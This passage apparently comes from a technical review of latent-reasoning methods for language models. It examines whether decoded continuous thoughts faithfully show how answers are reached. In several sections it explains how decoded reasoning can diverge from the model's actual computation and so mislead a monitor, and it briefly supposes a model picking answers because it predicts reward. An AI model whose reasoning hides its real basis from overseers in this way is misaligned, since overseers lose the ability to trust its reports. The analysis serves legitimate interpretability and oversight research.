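LaDiR (Latent Diffusion Reasoner) applies this to solutions of math problems. Diffusion methods generate data by removing noise step by step, and flow matching is the version that worked best for Kang and colleagues. They split each solution into sentences and compress each sentence into its own block of four or six vectors. A block of four represents 22 tokens of text on average.

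The encoder is a fine-tuned copy of a language model. The decoder is a frozen copy of the same model, so the encoder has to learn codes that an ordinary language model can take as input. While training the autoencoder, Kang and colleagues add strong noise to the codes and replace 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 84.2% with both corruptions, 68.3% without the noise and 70.2% without the random tokens.

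The reasoning model, LLaMA 3.1 8B in the main mathematics experiments, generates the blocks in order, denoising each one given the question and the earlier blocks. After each block, a small classifier predicts whether another block or the answer should follow. The reasoning model then writes the answer from the question and the finished blocks, without decoding the blocks into text.

During the first stage of training, the earlier blocks always come from the encoder. At test time the model generates them itself, and its errors accumulate. A second stage therefore has the model generate its own blocks from noise and backpropagates the answer loss through the denoising steps. Without this stage, GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.8% to 57.8%. Kang and colleagues kept the flow-matching loss throughout because they expected the thoughts to collapse if trained on the answer loss alone.

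The decoder can turn a block into text at any point during denoising. In one puzzle, the model had to reach 81 using the numbers 43, 9, 54 and 25. When noise still made up 80% of the mixture, the block decoded to 43+8=51, 54−24=30, 51+30=81. At 25% noise it decoded to the correct solution, 43+9=52, 54−25=29, 52+29=81, and the decoded solution did not change after that. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model revises its reasoning as it denoises.

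All three equations in the early text are correct and the last one reaches 81, but 8 and 24 are not among the given numbers. A language-model decoder can apparently write correct arithmetic from a badly blurred code. Kang and colleagues switched off answer generation for these puzzles and scored the decoded text itself, so the example can't show whether a separate answer would have depended on the thought.

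### FLaRe's code for a whole chain

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) presents FLaRe (Flow-based Latent Reasoning), a method that compresses the whole chain into a single code. This is feasible because FLaRe compresses equations instead of sentences. The equation chains in GSM8k-Aug have a median length of 21 tokens, about the length of one of LaDiR's sentences. In the paper's tests, eight vectors were enough to recover almost every unseen equation chain exactly, but fewer than half of the chains written in English.

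The encoder, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, reads the equations followed by eight learned markers, or slots. Its final hidden state at each slot gives the means and standard deviations for 512 numbers, so a code has 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers.

Three kinds of corruption smooth the space:

- Random tokens replace 30% of the equation tokens that the encoder reads, while the decoder still has to write the original equations.
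- Half of the codes receive Gaussian noise. The noisy code is 0.7 times the original plus 0.71 times the noise, so the two have nearly equal weight.
- Dropout, at a rate of 0.4, blanks out parts of the code at random.

According to Ouali and colleagues, without these corruptions a thought that is close to the right code may keep the solution's plan but decode to different numbers. Accurate reconstruction alone isn't enough, since some of the autoencoders that reconstructed text best produced codes that the reasoning model could hardly generate.

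The decoder is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, unlike LaDiR's frozen one, and it learns to write two versions of the reasoning. On the symbolic route it receives only the code and writes the equations, r_sym. On the language route it also receives the question and writes the same steps in English, r_lang. Each route has its own reconstruction term:

L_VAE = E[−log p(r_sym | z) − log p(r_lang | z, q)] + β KL(q(z | r_sym) ‖ N(0, I))

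In one of Ouali and colleagues' examples, the question is how many orange trees Lucy must harvest to earn $80 if each tree bears 4 oranges and each orange sells for $2. The symbolic chain is 4\*2=8, 80/8=10. In the English version, each tree brings in $8, so Lucy needs ten trees. On the symbolic route, the numbers 4, 2 and 80 have to come from the code. On the language route, the decoder also sees the question and can take those numbers from it, along with the trees and the dollars. A fluent English explanation is therefore weak evidence about what the code contains, because the decoder could work out part of the solution itself.

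The decoder can calculate the results, 8 and 10, so they need not come from the code. SIM-CoT's decoder can do the same with the 84 in the watermelon problem. Ouali and colleagues suggest that their large decoder may have helped because the encoder can leave out details that the decoder can recover, which gives the reasoning model an easier target.

### Generating a thought and answering from it

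The autoencoder stays frozen after training. A third model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in the standard setup, learns to generate the codes by flow matching. Its targets are the encoder's means, rescaled so that every number has a similar spread. It takes the question, the time t and the eight noisy slots as input and refines all the slots together. FLaRe runs the denoising process once, however many steps the chain has, while LaDiR denoises one block after another.

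At each Euler step, the model predicts one velocity with the question and one without it. It then exaggerates the difference by a factor of four:

v_guided = v(z_t, t, no question) + 4[v(z_t, t, q) − v(z_t, t, no question)]

This technique, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the question's influence on the thought. It requires two passes through the model per step, or 40 passes for the usual 20 steps. Ouali and colleagues estimate that a version of LaDiR with one block per equation would need about 130 passes for an average GSM8K problem.

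FLaRe also trains on noisier points than LaDiR. When t is close to 1, the noisy point reveals most of the code, so the network can predict the velocity by removing the remaining noise, without solving the problem. Near t = 0, it must rely almost entirely on the question. Ouali and colleagues therefore choose t so that half of the training points lie below 0.12, whereas LaDiR spreads them evenly between 0 and 1. They also had a larger language model write 216,000 additional chains for questions in the training set, so that different noise could lead to different solutions to the same problem.

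The same model writes the answer from the question and the thought. Its answer loss is −log p(a | q, z), and the training objective is five times the flow-matching loss plus this answer loss. If the model saw only perfect codes during training, it would misread the imperfect thoughts it generates. So half of the time it reads an encoder's code mixed with up to 30% noise, and the other half it reads its own estimate of the finished code. It gets this estimate by following the predicted velocity to t = 1. In the two-dimensional example, this leads from (−0.3, 0.35) to (0.9, −0.25), short of the true code at (1.2, −0.4).

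No gradient passes from the answer loss back through this estimate, so the loss can't adjust a thought to make the answer easier to produce. It can still change the weights that the two tasks share.

### Self-training on decoded answers

A second, much shorter stage uses 100,000 new questions with answers but no written reasoning. The model generates eight thoughts for each question, and the frozen decoder turns them into equations. Ouali and colleagues keep every distinct chain whose last number matches the correct answer. At the start of this stage, about 65% of the questions yielded at least one such chain. The encoder compresses the kept chains into codes, which become new targets for flow matching.

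The check covers only the last number, so wrong reasoning that ends in the right answer can enter the training data. In the watermelon problem, where the answer is 21, a thought that decoded to 0.3×120=36, 36−15=21 would pass even though nothing justifies the 15. The check also takes its number from the decoder's text, so a thought can pass even when the reasoning model would have produced a wrong answer from it.

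The answer loss addresses that second problem. For each training question, the model generates a fresh thought from noise in ten steps and then predicts the correct answer. This time the gradient runs back through all ten steps, so training can change the thought as well as how the model reads it. Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiment showed that training on answers can turn readable vectors into gibberish. FLaRe's flow-matching loss gives some protection against this because it keeps pulling the thoughts towards codes that the frozen decoder can read. A quarter of that loss comes from replayed first-stage examples.

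With the 1-billion-parameter model, FLaRe answered 55.3% of the GSM8K problems correctly after the first stage and 59.1% after the second. LaDiR, trained on the same questions and chains as FLaRe's first stage, answered 40.6% correctly. The LaDiR result comes from a reimplementation by Ouali and colleagues, which compresses each equation into three vectors. The comparison favours FLaRe's recipe on short equation chains, but it doesn't show how the two would compare on the prose solutions for which Kang and colleagues designed LaDiR.

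### Direct and decoded readings

Every FLaRe thought can yield two answers. The direct reading is the answer the reasoning model writes from the question and the thought. For the decoded reading, the frozen decoder writes out the equations from the thought alone, and a simple text match extracts the last number. Only the direct reading counts as the system's answer, and the decoded reading is a probe.

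Suppose the thought for Lucy's problem carries the 80 and the 8 but not the 10. The decoder would write 80/8= and then work out the 10, while the reasoning model would have to do the division before producing its first answer token, without writing anything down. The decoder can also turn a slightly misplaced thought into a well-formed chain. For both reasons, the decoded reading tolerates more error in the thought than the direct reading does. After the second stage, the decoded reading was correct on 62.6% of the problems, against 59.1% for the direct reading.

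The direct reading has an advantage of its own, because the reasoning model is given the question and the decoder on this route isn't. A correct decoded reading shows that the thought contains enough for a capable decoder to reach the answer. But even when the two readings agree, that content could be a parallel summary that the model's answer doesn't depend on. Ouali and colleagues test for this dependence separately, by giving the model a thought that it generated for an altered question.

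Decoding also takes time. With 20 steps, the direct reading took 461 milliseconds per problem on an RTX 3090 graphics card and the decoded reading took 959, while a model that writes its steps took 267. FLaRe is faster only when it uses fewer steps. With two, the direct reading took 68 milliseconds and reached 57.4%, which Ouali and colleagues present as 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning. They base that figure on another group's released model, which scored 59.3%. When they ran written reasoning themselves, it scored 62.5%, which would lower the share to 92%.

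### Reconstructing the question at test time

FLaRe's autoencoder learns from reference chains, which don't exist for a new question. In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose using the question itself as the signal. A reader can notice when written reasoning drops a condition of the problem, but can't see that a vector has lost the same condition. The researchers therefore train the model to recover the question from its latent thoughts just before it answers.

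Their method, ReLAT, first has the model produce 16 thoughts. Each is a weighted average of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, with the model's next-token probabilities as weights. The same model then has to reproduce the question Q from these thoughts E:

L_ReLAT = −Σₖ log p(qₖ | E, q₁, …, qₖ₋₁)

The gradient runs back through the thoughts but changes only a small set of added weights (low-rank adapters). After 16 updates, the adapted model answers from the question alone, without reading the 16 thoughts, so reconstruction can improve the answer only through the adapters. The adapters return to their starting values before the next question.

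On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 50.0% of the problems unaided and 73.3% with ReLAT. LatentMAS, which passes internal states forward without such a check, reached 56.7%. ReLAT averaged 67.1% and LatentMAS 61.1% across five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and programming.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a control that trains the adapters to predict the question's tokens without passing through the thoughts. It scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 63.3% for ReLAT, so passing through the thoughts seems to matter. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and ReLAT's lead over LatentMAS on the 2024 exam is five problems. The result also depends on the learning rate, since halving it lowered ReLAT's accuracy on the 2024 exam from 73.3% to 63.3%. The procedure is also slow, taking 1,168 seconds per problem compared with 434 for the unaided model.

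Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a recoverable question doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Thoughts that only copied the question would get a perfect score but contain no reasoning. Their view that recoverability is necessary is doubtful. Once a model has worked out that 84 watermelons are left, it no longer needs the original 120 or the 30%, and a thought containing neither could still lead to the right answer. FLaRe's symbolic codes omit names and units by design, so nobody could recover the full wording of Lucy's problem from 4\*2=8, 80/8=10, although the equations solve it.

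## What a decoding loss can and cannot guarantee

A decoder may be able to write out the correct steps from a model's thoughts even if the model did not reason by those steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) averages small groups of continuous thoughts, compares each average with the hidden states of a model that writes the same step in words, and finds the two similar and linearly related. It concludes from this that the thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". The comparison supports calling them compressed, but whether they are faithful depends on how the model uses them.

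The same gap exists for decoding losses. Much of what they can and can't guarantee follows from the training objectives alone, so any argument here without a citation is a deduction from those objectives.

### What a low loss establishes

Under teacher forcing, the penalties on the tokens of a step add up to −log p(s | z), where p(s | z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the whole step s. Let L̄ be the average of this loss over many problems that the decoder hasn't trained on. Information theory then gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(s; z), which measures how much seeing the thought reduces uncertainty about the text:

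I(s; z) ≥ H(s) − L̄

Here H(s) is the entropy of the step, or the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the thought. If, for example, the entropy were 12 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and the average loss were 1.4, the thoughts would carry at least 10.6 nats of information about their steps. The bound holds for any decoder, though a poor one weakens it by raising the loss.

A low decoding loss shows that the decoder can recover the text from the thought, which an answer loss alone doesn't guarantee. But it doesn't guarantee that the answer uses the content that the decoder reads. SIM-CoT and SELR both minimise the sum of a decoding loss, which depends on the thought and the text, and an answer loss, which depends on the question, the thought and the answer. Neither loss depends on both the text and the answer, so the sum is low whenever each loss is low by itself.

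The thoughts also add no information about the answer beyond what the question contains, because the model computes them from the question (and, in FLaRe, from random noise). With unlimited computing power, the model could answer just as well without them. They are useful because a language model has only a fixed number of layers in which to produce the first token of its answer, and a thought can supply a result that those layers would otherwise have to compute. How much the model relies on the thoughts therefore depends on whether using them is easier than working directly from the question.

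### A thought in two parts

Suppose each thought has two parts, z = (u, v). They could be two halves of the vector or two sets of directions in it. The decoder reads only u, and the model answers from v and the question x:

p(s | z) = p(s | u) and p(a | x, z) = p(a | x, v)

If u contains what the decoder needs and v contains what the model needs to produce the answer, both losses can be close to zero. Changing u then changes the decoded text but not the answer.

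In the watermelon problem, suppose u contains the numbers 120 and 36, from which the decoder writes 120−36=84, and v contains a separate copy of the 84. Three quarters of the remaining melons go, so the answer is a quarter of 84, or 21. The three invented models in this table get the answer without any further thoughts and differ only in where they get it from. When the edit changes the 36 in u to 20, the decoder writes 120−20=100 for all three.

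| Source of the answer | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| u: (120 − 36)/4 | 21 | 25 |
| v: 84/4 | 21 | 21 |
| The question: 0.7 × 120/4 | 21 | 21 |

Before the edit, all three models produce the same text and the same answer. If they do so with the same probabilities on every problem, their losses are also identical, and we can tell them apart only by making the edit, not from loss curves or test scores.

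The model that answers from v is less worrying than the one that answers from the question. The decoder reads u, but u and v are copies of the same quantity, so the text accurately reports what the answer depends on as long as the two agree. On an unfamiliar problem, v could be wrong while u is right, and a monitor reading the text would not see the error. The model that answers from the question never subtracts 36 from 120 to get its answer, so its decoded text is a parallel summary even when every number in it is correct.

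FLaRe makes a separate v harder to form. Its encoder reads only the equations, so the codes that the reasoning model learns to imitate can't contain any working that the equations don't determine. The reasoning model can still use the question directly, because it receives the question again when it answers.

### What teacher forcing gives away

A thought can also contain less than the text a decoder writes from it, because teacher forcing lets the decoder compute a step's result itself, such as the 84 in SIM-CoT's second watermelon equation. The information bound also allows this. In the first equation, 0.3×120= leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the 36 adds nothing to H(s). The loss requires the thought to supply 0.3, 120 and the choice of multiplication. The reasoner can take all of these from the wording of the question, so a first thought can have a near-zero loss without containing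 the result of any calculation.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a general version of this leak. Their test problem is a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives a list of the edges and has to write the path to the goal. Choosing the first node after the centre requires looking ahead. But during training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier nodes, so it can find every node after the first by looking up the edge from the previous node. This leaves too little signal for learning to choose the first node. Both the Transformer and Mamba failed on new graphs of the same kind as those in training.

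The leak ruins the predictions in that problem, but in step decoding it makes the decoded equations look excellent even though the thoughts contain less information than the equations do.

Later steps partly fix this, because each intermediate result is an input to the next equation. But the final answer, 21, is never an input, so no step loss requires any thought to contain it. If the last decoded equation ends in 21 and the model also answers 21, the decoder and the model may have computed the subtraction separately.

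Even when the decoder continues from its own words, it can still work out results from the text instead of getting them from the continuous thought. Once it has written 0.3×120=, it can compute the 36 just as it did in training. Continuing from its own words also lets early mistakes compound, a known weakness of teacher forcing that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes.

Fan and colleagues measured the combined effect on LOTUS-aux. The auxiliary decoder's first choice matched the reference token 84.3% of the time when it received the correct earlier tokens, and 64.5% when it continued from its own. Only part of this difference of about 20 points comes from the leak, where the correct tokens supply information that the thoughts lack. A single early error can also misalign every later token with the reference, and a valid step that differs from the reference counts as wrong.

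A decoder that can't calculate closes the leak, which is the advantage of LOTUS's LM head. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a similar remedy on their graphs. They trained the model to predict several future tokens at once without seeing the correct earlier ones, and in some settings it learned to find the path.

### Two bottlenecks

SELR's decoding pass leaves out the image and the question, so the thoughts have to carry all the context the solution needs. Zhao and colleagues therefore call them a "self-contained information bottleneck". The thoughts in FLaRe's symbolic route also have to carry all the context.

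Self-contained thoughts may still contain no reasoning. Under SELR's full-chain loss, the thoughts could hold just a compressed copy of the question. The model could then solve the problem in writing while it decodes, as an ordinary chain-of-thought model would. The loss would be low and the decoded steps correct, but the model would have worked them out only after it had answered. SELR's single-step loss and SIM-CoT make this harder, because the decoder would have to produce the third equation without writing the first two.

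Making the answer depend on the thoughts requires a different bottleneck, between the question and the answer. In SIM-CoT, SELR, LOTUS and FLaRe, the model can use the question while it writes the answer. If it had to answer from the thoughts alone, p(a | z), instead of from the question and the thoughts, p(a | x, z), it could tell questions apart only through the thoughts and would have to use them to get the answers right.

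In a Coconut-style model, information from the question could reach the answer tokens without passing through the vector that the decoder reads, even if the answer tokens were prevented from attending to the question. When the model processes a thought, every layer attends to the question and computes new vectors at the thought's position, and the answer tokens can attend to those vectors. A strict way to prevent this would be to feed the thoughts into a fresh pass without the question, as SELR does for decoding, and generate the answer there.

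Even a strict bottleneck would rule out only the model that answers from the question, not the one that answers from v, because v is part of the thought. To rule out both, the answer has to come from the decoded text. FLaRe's decoded reading works this way, but it is only a probe and is slower than ordinary written reasoning.

### Why the answer may use the decoded content anyway

The two-part thought is possible, but training may rarely produce it. Decodable thoughts contain useful results, and using them helps a model with limited depth. The 84 in 3/4×84=63 is not in the question, so some part of the system has to compute it before the decoder can write that equation. If the reasoner has computed it, using the result is easier than solving the problem again. The last thought is especially useful because it has to provide both 84 and 63, so the model needs only one subtraction to get the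 answer.

Answering directly from the question is also often too hard. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved 38.3% of the GSM8K problems when trained to answer without reasoning, and 70.0% with LOTUS. On many problems, then, the LOTUS model probably uses results from its latent positions that it couldn't have computed in a single pass. Those results could be the decoded content or something else the model computes at the same positions.

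Thoughts build on one another, which strengthens the case because the loss on a later step also trains the earlier thoughts. In CoLT, Hu and colleagues let the later thoughts and the answer attend to all earlier thoughts. If the answer uses the last thought, an error in the first one can carry through to the answer.

Attention makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues found that in Coconut and CODI, which have no decoding loss, influence often skips intermediate thoughts, whereas in written reasoning it mostly passes from one step to the next. The links between thoughts could also connect only the parts that the decoder reads, so that each u depends on the u before it but the answer depends on none of them. Editing one thought would then change the later equations, so the chain would still look like reasoning.

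Shared weights are another reason to expect the model's answers to rely on the content that can be decoded. In SELR, any change to the weights that makes an 84 easier to decode also affects how the model handles an 84 when it answers. Keeping two representations of the same number would take up parameters the model could put to better use, so a single representation is likely, especially if the model is small and has a lot to learn.

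A decoding loss doesn't force the model to reason with u, because the decoding prompt tells the model which task it is doing. With the same weights, the model can use u after that prompt and v without it. Zhao and colleagues support their claim of faithfulness by measuring how closely the decoded text resembles the reference and by having GPT-4o rate how well the text agrees with the answer. All three models in the table would do equally well on both measures.

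Limited capacity could force a common representation if a thought had room for only one copy of each result. FLaRe shows that extra content can lower accuracy. When Ouali and colleagues enlarged the code from 8 slots to 32, the decoder reproduced 99.4% of chains exactly, up from 96.8%, but the accuracy of the direct reading fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. They explain that the reasoning model has to generate every additional detail the code preserves.

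Still, the code has plenty of room for a second copy. A chain of 21 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 contains at most 357 bits of information, and FLaRe's standard code has 4,096 numbers. That is less than a tenth of a bit per number, so the code is probably not full, even with the noise added in training. A tight limit on the size of the thought would not stop the model from using the question, which is outside the thought. If anything, it would encourage the model to use the question more.

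How the model learns may matter more than how much a thought can hold. If the model already gives the correct answer token probability p, the answer loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. Once the model reaches p = 0.99 by using the question alone, that push is a hundredth of its full strength and does little to make the model use the thought as well. Likewise, a model that first learns to use the thought gets little push to answer from the question alone. Coconut and LOTUS start from models that write their steps before answering. Such a model may continue to rely on its intermediate steps as thoughts replace the text, whereas a model that has learned to answer from the question alone is under less pressure to start using the thoughts.

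Gradient descent is therefore most likely to produce a model that relies on the decoded content when the problem is too long to solve in one pass, the thoughts have little spare room, and the model learns to use written steps before it learns to use thoughts. Even these conditions don't prove that a model relies on the content, because one that doesn't can satisfy the objective equally well. Only changing the thoughts can show whether it does. In a test by Ouali and colleagues, answers followed the reasoning for an altered question in 97% of cases when that reasoning was written out, but in at most 40% when it was a FLaRe thought.

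### What the training labels leave out

A decoding loss compares the decoded text with a reference solution, which may differ from what the model did. Suppose a model gets from 120 watermelons to 84 by multiplying by 0.7, but the reference first computes 0.3×120=36 and then 120−36=84. If the decoder reported 0.7×120=84, the loss would be high. Training therefore pushes the model to also encode 0.3 and 36 in its thoughts, although its own method needs neither. The model may adopt the reference method, but it can also lower the loss by keeping its own method and adding a summary of the reference steps to its thoughts.

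This is worse when the model gets a training problem wrong. If it would answer 25 to the watermelon problem, the target for the decoder is still the correct chain that ends in 21. SIM-CoT, SELR and LOTUS apply their decoding losses to every training problem, whether or not the model can solve it. When the model's thoughts lead to a wrong answer, the loss still rewards decoding them into correct reasoning and penalises an accurate account of the mistake. The answer loss counteracts this by training the model to answer correctly, but it does not reward a description of the error.

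FLaRe's autoencoder avoids this conflict because its decoder is trained to reproduce whichever chain the encoder was given. But its training chains also contain only solutions.

Models can also reach answers in ways that reference solutions never describe. A model might output a number that is typical of the answers to similar problems, or choose an operation because a phrase in the problem often accompanies it. In a setting where oversight matters more, it might choose an answer because it predicts that the answer will be rewarded. A decoder trained on arithmetic solutions isn't trained to report any of this. It has learned to write only equations, so it writes equations even when a thought contains such content. FLaRe's training makes a well-formed chain especially likely, because the decoder learns to write clean equations from deliberately damaged codes. If the decoded text contains nothing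 suspicious, the reason may be that the decoder has no way to express such content.

A readout can still include steps from a valid solution other than the reference solution used for the labels. Fan and colleagues tested this by reading LOTUS's thoughts through the LM head on problems with a second valid solution. Of the numbers that appeared only in the second solution, 64.0% were among the five most likely tokens at some latent position, and 15.3% were the most likely token. At the position where each number was strongest, the average penalty was 4.28, compared with 8.16 for random numbers and 0.07 for numbers found only in the reference solution. In one problem with the answer 108, the readout included 24 and 18 from the alternative solution.

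So a readout can reveal a method that the problem's label leaves out. But the alternative methods were still arithmetic, and the decoder had learned from hundreds of thousands of other arithmetic solutions, so the result gives no reason to expect that the decoder could report a guess or a motive. The result also came from ranked lists of tokens, which can show several possibilities at once, whereas a decoder that writes a single chain has to leave most of them out.

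More varied labels would let the decoder produce a wider range of descriptions, but the labels would also have to be true of the model. To label a problem "the model guessed", someone would first have to know that it guessed, which is the kind of thing the decoder is supposed to reveal. Researchers could avoid this in a test by training a model to use a known shortcut, then checking whether a decoder that was not trained on descriptions of the shortcut describes it or outputs an ordinary solution instead.

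## Evidence from the decoded text

Most published evidence that trained thoughts are readable comes from decoding them and comparing the text with a reference solution or with the model's own answer. These comparisons don't alter anything in the model, so a good match can't show that the answer depends on the decoded content. But a mismatch can be evidence against that dependence. If the decoded equations end in 5 and the model answers 2, the equations are at best an incomplete account of how the model got its answer.

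### Case studies

SIM-CoT presents a few worked examples, like the watermelon problem, in which the decoded steps form a sensible solution and the model answers correctly. It doesn't report how often this happens over a whole test set. A few clean examples are easy to find, even with an unreliable decoder. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a decoder that got only 30% of the chains right would still produce about 400 correct ones to choose from.

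Wei and colleagues left the last thoughts out of their illustrations because they only repeat the final prediction, but these thoughts could help test whether the decoded text depends on what the model is doing. If the model is about to give a wrong answer and its last thoughts decode to that answer, the text probably reflects something the model computed. If they decode to the correct answer instead, the decoder may have learned to produce reference solutions whatever the model does. The appendix describes these thoughts only for problems where the model has already reached the correct answer, and in those cases both kinds of decoder would produce the same text.

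### Similarity to the reference text

Zhao and colleagues score the decoded text on a whole test set for the version of SELR that answers questions about images. They held out 5% of their training data and compared the decoded text with the reference summary, caption and reasoning. BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words the two texts share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words they have in common. Both have a maximum score of 100. GPT-4o also rated the similarity from 1 to 5.

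The SELR scores in this table are for the variant that draws the step to be decoded uniformly.

| Part of the chain | BLEU-4: Heima | BLEU-4: SELR | ROUGE-L: Heima | ROUGE-L: SELR | GPT-4o: Heima | GPT-4o: SELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 15.9 | 19.95 | 41.6 | 44.60 | 4.1 | 4.30 |
| Caption | 12.8 | 18.42 | 37.9 | 43.01 | 2.7 | 3.27 |
| Reasoning | 11.2 | 10.86 | 32.7 | 31.59 | 3.2 | 3.38 |

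SELR beats Heima on the summaries and captions, but the reasoning scores are close to a tie, with Heima slightly ahead on two of the three measures. The variant with exponential draws does a little better on reasoning, with a BLEU-4 of 11.37, but its ROUGE-L of 32.08 is still below Heima's. These results don't fully support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that SELR consistently beats Heima on all three parts.

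The reasoning part matters most because a summary restates the question and a caption describes the image, so a thought could contain everything needed for both without containing any reasoning. SELR's captions and reasoning both average between 3 and 4 on GPT-4o's scale, where a 3 means that the texts are related but differ notably, for instance because the decoded one contains significant factual errors.

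Measures of shared wording also miss the errors that matter most. One of the paper's example questions is about a map of Maryland, on which Kent County lies south of Cecil County. A decoded chain that put Kent to the north would get the only fact in question wrong, but could share nearly all its words with the reference. Stock phrases such as "I will analyze", common in this kind of data, raise the score without showing that the thought contains anything specific to the problem.

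### Agreement between the text and the answer

Zhao and colleagues added a consistency metric because similarity to a reference can't show whether the decoded text fits what the model did. GPT-4o rates how well the text agrees with the model's final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best variant averaged 0.53 when its answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the text reflects "genuine reasoning content rather than generic post-hoc outputs".

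The gap is some evidence against generic text, which should fit right and wrong answers about equally badly. It is not evidence of faithfulness, as a comparison with two imaginary decoders makes clear:

| Decoder | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the reasoning behind the model's answer, including mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Writes the reference solution whatever the model did | 1 | 0 | 1 |
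| SELR, best variant | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A perfectly faithful decoder would have no gap, because it would turn the thoughts behind a wrong answer into the faulty reasoning that produced it. A decoder that ignores the model's reasoning would have the largest possible gap. A more faithful decoder should therefore score higher on wrong answers, but the variant that Zhao and colleagues rank as the most faithful has the lowest such score of the three they tested, 0.24 against 0.26 and 0.27.

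A decoder could also easily produce SELR's scores without being faithful. Suppose it states the reference conclusion on 29% of problems and otherwise writes text so vague that GPT-4o scores it 0.34 whatever the answer. It would average 0.29 + 0.71×0.34 = 0.53 on right answers and 0.71×0.34 = 0.24 on wrong ones. Difficulty could contribute too, since a hard question may lead to both a wrong answer and a garbled text. Separating these explanations would require counting how often the decoded text ends at the model's answer, and how often at the correct one, when the model is wrong.

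On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, SELR scores 0.210 on the same metric and Heima scores 0.167. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to SELR's use of one model for both reasoning and decoding. But SELR also answers more of these questions correctly (65.1% against 59.9%), and right answers get higher consistency scores. If the gap in consistency between right and wrong answers were as large here as on the held-out data (0.23 for this variant), the difference in accuracy alone would account for about 0.012 of the 0.043 difference between SELR and Heima. Both scores are also very low. GPT-4o's ratings indicate little agreement between SELR's decoded text and its answers, even though almost two thirds of those answers are right.

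The paper includes one clear mismatch between the decoded reasoning and the model's answer, on an arithmetic problem. Tom's ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the problem asks how long the return takes. SELR's thoughts decoded to 4−1=3, 3\*10=30, 30/6=5, which is correct, but the model answered 2. Zhao and colleagues label this an unfaithful decoding and caution against taking "self-explainable" as a guarantee of transparency.

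The thoughts may have contained the 30 or the 5 without the model using them, or they may have contained no results at all. The only numbers that don't come from an earlier equation are 4, 1, 10 and 6, all from the question. A decoder that writes the whole chain at once could have done the arithmetic itself, from thoughts that held little more than a plan and these four numbers. Either way, a monitor who read the equations would have expected the answer 5.

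### Reading intermediate results in order

FLaRe's reading test is stricter than a similarity score. Ouali and colleagues check whether the decoded thought contains all the intermediate results of the reference solution in the right order. The models they test include PCCoT, which refines 24 thoughts in parallel, and a control that learned to answer without reasoning. To read the control, they insert six pauses where the thoughts would be.

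| Model | How the researchers read it | Problems with all results in order |
|---|---|---|
| Control with six pauses | Top token from the LM head | 3.8% |
| PCCoT | Top token from the LM head | 7.8% |
| Coconut | Top token from the LM head | 19.1% |
| CODI | Top token from the LM head | 38.5% |
| FLaRe | Equations written by its decoder | 48.6% |

Random values pass this test at most 0.3% of the time, so the decoded text is far from chance. The methods are harder to compare because their decoders differ so much. The LM head gives one token per thought, and Coconut and CODI have six thoughts, some of which decode to punctuation. FLaRe's 3-billion-parameter decoder can generate as many tokens as needed and can do calculations.

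The matching rules partly offset this advantage. FLaRe's decoder has to write every value in full, including the final answer, whereas a value read through the LM head counts if its first token is right. This difference matters only for numbers above 999, which the model splits into several tokens. A correct solution that takes a different route also counts as a miss, and FLaRe trained on several solutions per question. Its decoded answer is right on 62.6% of problems, so on at least 14% of problems the decoder reaches the correct answer but fails the test.

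CODI's score depends as much on the criterion as on the reader. It scored between 75% and 97% on the more lenient top-five test of Shen and colleagues. It scores 38.5% when the test accepts only top tokens, requires a fixed order and includes wrong answers.

Ouali and colleagues conclude from the control's low score that the readings do come from the thoughts. But unlike the other models, the control has no thoughts and never trained on written steps. Aswal and colleagues' filler-token control did train on written steps, and intermediate results appeared in it even without thoughts. The 3.8% may therefore mostly reflect what a model learns from written steps, whether or not it feeds any vectors back.

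### When the direct and decoded readings disagree

FLaRe gives two answers from each thought, so mismatches are easy to count. With the usual 20 denoising steps, the decoded answer scores 62.6% and the direct answer 59.1%. Ouali and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder's ability to repair an imperfect thought as it writes out the steps.

Their ablations give this explanation some support. They trained FLaRe with four different decoders, from a frozen one with 1 billion parameters to a fine-tuned one with 3 billion. Both readings improved with the stronger decoders, but the decoded reading stayed about 6 points ahead. The codes also differed between decoders, so this isn't a clean test of decoder strength. Still, the lead should have grown if it came mainly from a larger and better trained decoder, so writing the steps out may be enough to produce it.

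Access to the question helps the decoder much more. When the decoder was trained to write only equations, from the code alone, the decoded answers scored 55.6%, 7 points above the model's own answers (48.6%). The gap grew to 13.5 points (59.8% against 46.3%) when it was trained to write only English and could also see the question. The decoded answers got better while the model's own answers got worse, as we would expect if the decoder was solving part of the problem itself.

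When the decoder repairs an error in the model's thoughts, the text describes the model less accurately, even though it is a better solution. If the thought behind a wrong answer contained an error and the decoder corrected it, a monitor would read reasoning that the model never completed. Direct answers are correct on 59.1% of problems and decoded answers on 62.6%, so the decoded answer is right and the direct answer wrong on at least 3.5% of problems. The true share could be much higher, because the direct answer may also be right on many problems where the decoded answer is wrong.

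With fewer denoising steps, the mismatch runs the other way:

| Denoising steps | Direct reading | Decoded reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 60.8% |
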